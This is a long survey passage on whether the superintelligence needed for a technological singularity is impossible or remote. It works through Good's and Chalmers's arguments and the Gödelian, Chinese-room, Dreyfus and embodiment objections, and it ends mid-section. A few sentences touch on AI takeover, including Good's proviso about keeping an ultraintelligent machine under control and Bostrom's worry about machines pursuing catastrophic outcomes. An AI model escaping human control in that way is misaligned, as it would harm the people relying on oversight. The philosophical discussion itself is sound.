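# Whether the superintelligence that a singularity requires is impossible or remote

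## The singularity argument and the role of superintelligence in it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of intelligent machines creates a more intelligent one until they become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human. This process is usually called an "intelligence explosion", a term from the statistician I. J. Good. Sceptics, many of them cognitive scientists and psychologists, argue that superintelligence is either impossible to build or a very long way off, and that there can be no singularity without it. How strong this objection is depends on what the argument for a singularity assumes and which assumption the sceptic rejects.

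### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

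The explosion comes from repetition, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this repetition implicit in Good's wording. Good's definition already includes skill in designing machines, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity beats them at that one too. How people would build the first such machine is a separate question, and so is whether what it could do would happen.

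### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers took up both matters. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. The steps use three grades of machine intelligence. Human-level AI, which Chalmers writes simply as "AI", is at least as intelligent as an average human. Greater-than-human AI ("AI+") is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence ("AI++") is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

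- **Equivalence:** there will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** if there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI, soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification:** if there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He deliberately chose generous limits. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and later advocates such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected one within decades.

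A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people decide against building such machines or the machines decide against building successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. The definition is narrow because the argument's conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

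Chalmers also made two stipulations that matter for the sceptical case. He defined intelligence by behaviour, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious or understands anything. And he did not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

### The support for each premise

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact according to laws, and that people will before long be able to emulate it. An emulation would behave roughly as a human does, and so would be human-level AI. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on the original article, Chalmers guessed that simulating individual cells and their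 connections well would take until about 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for a body and surroundings.

A companion argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers later gave this argument a secondary role, partly because of a point from two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Even if intelligence evolved on almost no planets, any beings who asked how easily it evolves would find themselves on a planet where it had. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce.

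The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation is not extendible on its own either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible. For example, if people made a human-level system by machine learning, they could then improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers expected human-level AI to come from a method like these, or from emulation that would then help people find one, for instance by running emulated researchers on faster hardware. The premise requires only a small improvement, enough to surpass the most intelligent human.

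Chalmers treated amplification, which is Good's step, as a mathematical induction. The first greater-than-human system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If each system can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least that amount, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. This condition depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

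The singularity argument depends heavily on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but thought the thesis had some plausibility. His example was that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. The thesis only has to hold within one class of systems that people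 can build, for as many generations as superintelligence takes. The claim that superintelligence would come "soon after" also assumes that these systems run on hardware much faster than a brain.

The argument assumes a scale on which intelligence can rise, and an argument that succeeds on one scale can fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Chalmers therefore gave a second version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires some capacity, perhaps programming ability, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that capacity. It also requires that other capacities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with the first.

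### Which singularities need superintelligence

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and the sceptical case applies to only some of them. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings, including a phase transition to new forms of social organisation and the inflexion point at which technological growth begins to slow. Most discussion falls into three schools, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007).

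The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The strong form of this view claims that change follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular technologies will arrive. Those technologies may include superintelligent machines, but the acceleration does not depend on them, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not rule out this kind of singularity.

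Vinge's event-horizon school holds that once minds more intelligent than humans exist, the future becomes much stranger than people imagine. On the strong version it becomes wholly unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind will do would take an equally good mind. Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983 with a comparison to the centre of a black hole. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk and Sam Altman borrowed the image in 2025 to announce that the singularity was at hand or had begun. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". He listed four ways to get it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and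 computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of these would bring on Vinge's singularity by producing what Chalmers calls greater-than-human intelligence, so the event-horizon school requires a smaller gap in intelligence than the one between humans and mice.

The third school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that minds more intelligent than people will use their intelligence to improve intelligence. In its strong form, it also holds that this feedback surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Chalmers's argument concerns this kind of singularity. Yudkowsky pointed out that the schools' strong claims conflict, since nobody can consistently extrapolate a smooth curve to 2099 and hold that superhuman minds will make the future unpredictable well before then.

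The technological singularity is different from a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg complained that the shared name had led people to dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real infinity, and shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

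### Kinds of superintelligence

"Superintelligence" also has several meanings, and what a sceptic has to rule out depends on which one is used. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. That definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, instead defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations. Neither definition requires a superintelligence to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice, as Chalmers's does. Both exclude programs that beat everyone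 at only one thing, whereas *AI as IA* (2025) uses the word in a weaker sense and classes the chess computer Deep Blue as a domain-specific superintelligence.

The difference between thinking faster and thinking better matters more for the argument. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weak" superhumanity, and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that would involve more than speed. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without arriving at a single human insight. Bostrom later made a similar distinction in a 2014 book, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. Bostrom added a collective kind, made up of many smaller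 intellects, which is strongest on tasks that divide into parallel parts.

There could also be an explosion in speed. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research, and that human-level AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would stop the process before that. Chalmers distinguishes this speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Showing that no mind can be much better than a human mind therefore wouldn't rule out a human-level mind that runs a million times faster.

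### What each kind of sceptic denies

Sceptical claims also differ in strength. The strongest is that superintelligence is impossible in principle, so that no amount of time or money would produce it. A weaker claim is that such a machine could exist but is infeasible in practice, because the resources needed to find or run it grow beyond anything people could supply. Those who call superintelligence remote accept that people can build it and deny only that they will do so soon. A sceptic may also accept that machines could be somewhat better than any human but deny that they could improve much further.

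| Sceptical claim | What it denies | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can match the human mind | Equivalence | Impossible in principle |
| Building a human-level machine is intractable | Equivalence, at the step where people acquire the capacity | Infeasible in practice |
| Intelligence is not one quantity that can keep rising | The scale behind all three premises | Impossible as defined |
| There is little room above the human level | Extension, if the ceiling is at the human level; amplification, if it is a little higher | Possible, with little room |
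| Each gain in intelligence buys a smaller one | Amplification, through the proportionality thesis | No runaway; slow progress may continue |
| Superintelligence is a long way off | The time limits | Possible but remote |
| People or machines will choose to stop | No premise; this is a defeater | None about possibility |

Sceptics often make several of these claims at once. By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 commentaries rejected the singularity outright, and only three of those addressed the argument in detail. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted the equivalence premise because he thought brains and their evolution might be too complex to reproduce. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against amplification. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that human minds belong to a higher computational class than any AI, which would defeat equivalence. He also argued that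 machines of the lower class can never create one of the higher, which would rule out superintelligence even if machines first matched people. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who did not engage with the premises, combined a claim of remoteness with the design claim that building a mind better than one's own would require complete knowledge of oneself.

The line between an infeasible project and a defeated one is also blurry, as Chalmers conceded. If the world lacks the energy or computing power to build a superintelligence, one could say that people have the capacity to build one but circumstances prevent them from using it, so the shortage doesn't refute any of the three premises. But one could also say that people never had the capacity, which would make at least one premise false.

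## Arguments that no machine can match the human mind

A sceptic can deny the first step of the singularity argument, the equivalence premise, which says that people will build human-level AI. Some sceptics appeal to theorems about what computers cannot do, and conclude that the human mind is not a computer. Others hold that machines lack something intelligence needs, such as understanding, practical skill, a body or a culture. If these sceptics are right, more time and money will not produce human-level AI. But their arguments rule out different things, and several still allow for a machine that does everything a superintelligence would do.

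### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and each rule is exact enough for a machine to apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no such system can capture all of mathematics. There will always be true mathematical statements that do not follow from the axioms, as Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*

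Gödel constructed, inside the system, a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, the formula is unprovable. That is what the formula states, so it is true. This first theorem covers every consistent formal system strong enough for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A second theorem, which follows from the first, is that no such system can prove the formula expressing its own consistency.

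### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that the first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Anyone with enough time and paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine produces as true then corresponds to a theorem of that formal system.
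3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

One objection to Lucas's argument is that adding the Gödel formula to the machine as an axiom would let the machine prove it. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine, which has a new Gödel formula. Even a machine that keeps adding such formulas automatically has a further one that it cannot prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a definite machine and the critic then finds a formula that it cannot prove.

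Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that such a victory is petty, since it is over one machine and never over all machines at once. Lucas accepted that the question which defeats the machine is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". But he wanted to show only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better, and one difference is enough for that. He allowed that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects.

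That concession matters a great deal for the singularity. Even if Lucas's argument succeeds completely, a machine that surpassed everyone at physics, engineering and AI research could start an intelligence explosion without being able to produce its own Gödel formula. Read literally, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to surpass people at this task too, but his reasoning about the design of better machines does not depend on that requirement.

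Lucas also made a concession that commentators mention less often. He thought it possible, though implausible, that a sufficiently complex machine would stop being predictable from its parts and would answer the Gödel question correctly. In that case, he wrote, people would have created a mind, and it would no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. His conclusion therefore concerns what to call such a system and does not imply that people could never build one.

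### Whether people know that they are consistent

Most critics attack the fourth step. Gödel proved that if the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true. To see that the formula is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. If the person is also a consistent formal system, then by Gödel's second theorem neither the person nor the machine can prove its own consistency. Both can prove the conditional statement but not its condition, so the supposed difference between them disappears. The logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam both raised versions of this objection before Lucas published.

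Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine could prove its Gödel formula. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. He added that a mind may reasonably affirm its own consistency on informal grounds, and that thinking must in any case assume it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* replies that having to assume something does not make it true. Lucas later pointed out that mathematicians have proved the consistency of arithmetic by reasoning from outside it. But those proofs rely on wider assumptions that could themselves be inconsistent, and it is unclear how people could reason from outside their own minds.

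The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that nobody can write down a system's Gödel formula without understanding the system well. If a formal system does describe human reasoning, it is probably too complicated for any human to understand. On this view, Lucas has shown at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification. Gödel had similarly concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude it.

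People, like machines, cannot consistently assert some true sentences. C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Other people can assert it consistently, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Another objection, from David Boyer in 1983, is that everything a person will ever say or write is finite, so a machine could in principle reproduce all of it. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could do, not just what the person happens to do. This may be a good reply in a debate about the nature of minds, but it gives less support to scepticism about superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would affect the world through the finite list of things it actually did.

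### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist and Nobel laureate Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and drew a bolder conclusion than Lucas had. According to a review of *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books, Penrose held that people do certain things non-computationally, so no computer could even imitate the brain's inputs and outputs. Computers would therefore never pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. If the argument worked, it would show that computers are limited in what they can do as well as in what they can understand.

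Penrose's first argument in *Shadows of the Mind* is that no formal system that people could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, captures human reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agreed but did not think this ruled out AI, because people may be a sound formal system without being able to tell that it is sound. To rule this out, Penrose argued that people could inspect the system's axioms and rules one at a time and recognise each as valid. Chalmers replied that this assumes a tidy, logic-like system, and that a program simulating a whole brain, or a network of artificial neurons, would look nothing like that. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain process itself, and nobody could check them by inspection. The same point applies to today's leading AI models, which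 are very large neural networks that their developers cannot read as lists of rules.

The second argument is more ingenious, and Chalmers complained that most commentators had missed it. Suppose that a formal system F captures a mathematician's powers of reasoning, and that she knows this. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, so she can infer that F is sound. A larger system, F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F", must be sound as well, because adding a truth to a sound system keeps it sound. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence. Yet the mathematician, who reasons as F does and knows that she is F, has exactly the powers of F′. This is a contradiction, and Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning. (Strictly, as Chalmers noted, what follows is that she cannot know that she is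 F. But that would still trouble AI researchers, since it would mean nobody could ever discover which program a human mind runs.)

Chalmers found the flaw in the premise that she knows for certain that she is sound. He showed that this premise produces a contradiction without any help from the idea that minds are computers. Take any reasoner, human or otherwise, who can do arithmetic, can draw simple logical consequences and can tell what it believes. Arithmetic provides a way to construct a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". The derivation then has three steps:

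1. If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe that it believed G, which G denies. So it would hold contradictory beliefs.
2. The reasoner can work this out for itself. It therefore knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe G, which means that G is true.
3. Suppose the reasoner is also certain that it is consistent. It now concludes that G is true, and so believes G, and so contradicts itself.

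Penrose's contradiction also arises for a reasoner that is not a computer, so it is no reason to reject the assumption that the mind is a computer. It is better to reject the assumption that people can be certain of their own soundness. Chalmers holds that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

The history of mathematics also gives some reason for caution about that certainty. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which was published in 1879 and accepted until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and differ from what mathematicians see to be "unassailably" true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott thought this term was too vague to support the argument.

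Penrose needed some physical process that computers cannot simulate, and he proposed quantum events in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum effects to show up easily in the activity of neurons. Penrose's proposal also limits what his argument could prove about machines in general. He wrote in *Emperor's new mind* that mental states depend on the same physical laws that govern inanimate objects. If so, people could in principle build a device that uses the same processes as the brain. Chalmers observed that the singularity argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer, or a computer at all.

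This reply weakens the case for the later premises, though, because much of their support comes from the advantages of software, which people can copy, edit and move to faster hardware. A mind that depended on delicate quantum processes might have none of these advantages. Even if people could build one, they would need new reasons to expect a better one soon after.

### The Gödelian argument since 2025

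The argument still appears in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness and places this one among those about input and output, because it implies that people grasp truths no computational system can derive. Penrose still defends the conclusion. In a 2024 conversation, which the Foundational Questions Institute released in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explained why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. In an undated interview, which TubeGraph summarises, he suggested calling current AI "artificial cleverness" and compared it to mathematics students who repeat what they have learned without understanding it. That complaint is weaker than the one in his books, because a machine that understands nothing may still produce excellent work.

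*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the formula in Gödel's second theorem demands more than consistency requires. In a weaker sense, associated with the mathematician David Hilbert, the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify their own consistency. The paper concludes that machines lack the built-in blind spot about themselves that Lucas and Penrose described. A defender of Lucas could answer that the original Gödel formula remains unprovable, which the paper accepts. Even so, the result weakens Lucas's suggestion that minds, unlike machines, can reflect on their own reliability. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) examines limits on AI in light of Gödel's and Turing's results, but explicitly does not aim to show a separation between AI systems and human reasoning.

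The progress of AI makes it hard to maintain that intelligent behaviour requires a special, non-computable insight, since ordinary computers already produce so much of that behaviour. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that Penrose and Douglas Hofstadter agreed that self-reference would decide whether AI succeeds, though Hofstadter thought it was the secret of intelligence and Penrose thought no program could capture it. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, as a by-product of learning to discuss everything else. This does not refute Penrose on consciousness, and Aaronson even leaves open the possibility that exotic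 physics has something to do with it.

### Bringsjord's computational classes

Selmer Bringsjord also argued from the theory of computation, which sorts machines into levels by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are at the Turing level. A super-Turing machine could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

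In Chalmers's account, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so no series of improvements to AI could ever lead to superintelligence. A secondary argument adds that humans are already super-Turing, in which case AI cannot even catch up with them. (Bringsjord has also attacked the belief in a singularity from another direction, as in Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, which classes it as a kind of faith.)

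The most important of Chalmers's four replies is that intelligence is not the same thing as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be Turing-level systems, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of the Turing level, so there may be plenty of room within it for superintelligence. One could add that a cheap laptop with enough memory belongs to the same class as the best AI system in the world.

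Chalmers's second reply is that the theorem covers only one sense of "create". It limits what a Turing-level system can produce from its own resources together with digital inputs and outputs. But an AI that could observe and manipulate non-computable processes in nature might send out an ordinary series of instructions that used those processes to assemble a super-Turing machine.

The other two replies address the secondary argument. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that humans are super-Turing, since the case Bringsjord had made for this elsewhere relied on Gödelian arguments. And if humans were super-Turing, their intelligence would presumably depend on non-computable processes in nature, which engineers might then use in a machine.

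The reply that an AI or an engineer could exploit a non-computable natural process is speculative, because nobody has found a natural process known to be non-computable. The reply about mice and Einstein is stronger. It works even if Turing-level systems can never create anything beyond their class, and it is enough to defeat the main argument.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's objection assumes that a machine behaves perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The person looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise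 only manipulates symbols by their form, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, work outside the room and still understand nothing. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols would connect to things in the world. Searle thought that the cameras would only supply more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Their disagreement hardly matters for the singularity, because Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are faultless. A room that answered questions about chip design equally well could help to design better chips.

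Searle nevertheless used his view against the idea of a dangerous superintelligence. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a 2014 article in the *New York Review of Books* that discussed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine's electrical states count as computation only because people interpret them as symbols. He held that a machine has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own, and could not have any without consciousness. He concluded that there was no reason to worry about malicious machines deciding to destroy humanity.

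The Chinese room argument does not support a conclusion this strong. A chess program has no desire to win, in Searle's sense, but it still chooses moves that beat its opponents. Bostrom was concerned with machines that are very good at selecting actions that lead to some outcome, which a machine can do whether or not it experiences anything. If Searle is right, the word "motive" does not literally apply to such a machine, but its actions would have the same consequences.

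Several recent articles make claims close to Searle's. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, accept that language models imitate thought and feeling uncannily well, but argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. These arguments against conscious machines are compatible with superintelligent ones, and the second article's distinction between intelligence and experience makes it easier to describe a superintelligence that has no experiences.

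Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede extend the demand for understanding to mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede deny that it is a proof, because they define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. That definition may well be a good account of what mathematicians value. But it measures what human readers get from the machine's work, and a machine could fall short because its mathematics is too advanced for them to follow.

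### Dreyfus on skill and first steps

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which attacked the AI of its time. Researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that beginners at chess or driving follow rules, but experts use long experience to respond directly to a whole situation, and often cannot state any rule they used. He also thought that rules would never be enough by themselves, because someone has to judge when a rule applies, and a further rule for deciding that raises the same problem. In his view, people manage because their bodies, needs and shared way of life show them what is relevant.

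Unlike Searle, Dreyfus made a claim about performance. He expected machines without this background to fail at tasks that people find easy. But his claim was about rule-based machines. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that relies on processes below the level of symbols, as networks of neurons do. Today's AI models are networks of this general kind, and they learn most of what they can do from examples rather than from written rules. So Dreyfus may have been right about why the rule-based approach struggled, but that is not an argument against the approach that replaced it.

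Dreyfus's other well-known argument is that AI researchers, when making predictions, kept treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to human-level AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with noticing this mistake. Dreyfus wrote that early success gives no assurance of reaching the goal, and his brother Stuart compared the researchers to someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Dreyfus applied the same criticism to the singularity and added that there was no reason to think human-level AI is even possible.

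The fallacy is real, but exposing it only removes a reason for optimism and does not show that any obstacle exists. Chalmers's case for human-level AI did not depend on extrapolating from early programs, since his main argument was that the brain is a mechanism that people could emulate. Dreyfus's criticism is more effective against people who infer from the recent pace of progress alone that superintelligence must follow. Machines have advanced much further than he expected, but that does not settle whether the same methods lead far beyond the human level.

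### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three commentators on Chalmers's article argued that AI would omit something essential, according to *Introduction* (Awret 2012), the editor's overview of the journal issues that carried the commentaries. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. She also discussed the thought experiment of replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones, which she found logically coherent but meaningless in practice.

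The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that the brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its surroundings. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution have refined human senses, and he did not believe anyone could simulate them successfully. He therefore expected an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued that information always depends on its context, which makes intelligence hard to define. Chalmers understood Nunn to fear that AI would leave out culture.

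Chalmers replied that if bodies and cultures are essential to intelligence, people can build them in. An AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems. People could also simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment, though this would take more resources than simulating the brain alone. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. His only reason was that values need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

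Chalmers answered Greenfield differently. He pointed out that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing, and that readers can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout. Emulating a brain should produce human-level understanding. Extendible methods should then produce more of it, and systems that understand more should be better at creating systems that understand more still. The dispute about the Chinese room matters to this version of the argument, because Searle denied that an emulation would understand anything and so would reject the first step. Chalmers accepts that step because he holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would share the person's consciousness and understanding.

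Recent authors have restated the bodily objection with newer neuroscience. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that consciousness arises in the brainstem, under the influence of body chemistry and emotion. She says the brain's signals are too chemically complex, too slow and too bound up with the rest of the body to reduce to binary logic. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, doubts that digital machines can reproduce a mind when they cannot faithfully simulate even simple chaotic systems.

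Chaos makes it hard to predict exactly what a given brain will do next. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow large, so a digital simulation, which rounds its numbers, soon diverges from the original. But two near-identical brains would also soon diverge from each other, and both would still be intelligent. Chalmers's argument requires only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour. An emulated engineer whose ideas differed from the original's but were equally good would be human-level AI. None of the leading AI systems is a brain emulation, so an obstacle to emulation need not be an obstacle to them.

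### Judging intelligence by behaviour

These answers rely on Chalmers's stipulation that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. Chalmers defended it by arguing that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious.

By adopting this definition, Chalmers weakens his conclusion for the sake of the argument. It no longer implies that a superintelligence would understand anything, have experiences or be a mind in the ordinary sense. The weaker conclusion is enough for someone asking whether machines could take over scientific research or cause a catastrophe, but anyone who hopes that superintelligent machines will be worthy successors to humanity, or who wants to upload their own mind to a computer, needs to know more.

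The stipulation also doesn't answer sceptics who deny that machines will ever behave in the required way. Penrose denied this in his books, as did Dreyfus for rule-based programs. Heylighen's claim that a disembodied AI would be much less capable is also about behaviour. Chalmers needs his other replies to answer these sceptics, and the suggested solution of building in whatever is missing may take time. If a machine could become intelligent only by handling physical objects and living in a society, it would have to learn at their pace, so fast hardware would help it less. This would not show that human-level AI is impossible, but it could weaken the claim that superintelligence would follow within decades.

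One objection applies even if intelligence is defined by behaviour and even if developers try to build in whatever machines lack. If the mind is partly non-physical and the non-physical part influences what people do, people might be unable to emulate that part or create it artificially, and human-level AI could be impossible. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, thought there was little evidence for this stronger kind of dualism but did not regard the matter as entirely settled. Since then, AI systems have come to perform most well-defined intellectual tasks better than most people. If intelligent behaviour does require a non-physical ingredient, it must do so only for the remaining tasks, and defenders of the objection would have to say which tasks those are and why they require it.

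Other sceptics argue that machines cannot match the human mind without appealing to anything non-physical. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AI cannot reach general intelligence because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the one that produces human thought. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show this to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed.

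## Arguments that building a human-level machine is intractable

A sceptic can accept that the human mind is a kind of machine and still argue that building another one is intractable. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but the time or computing power required grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to solve it in practice. If building human-level AI is intractable, the equivalence premise is false, and faster computers would barely help. Some sceptics support this claim with a mathematical proof, while others argue that brains are too complex for anyone to model.

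### The learning problem

The most ambitious attempt at a proof is by the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that cognition is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

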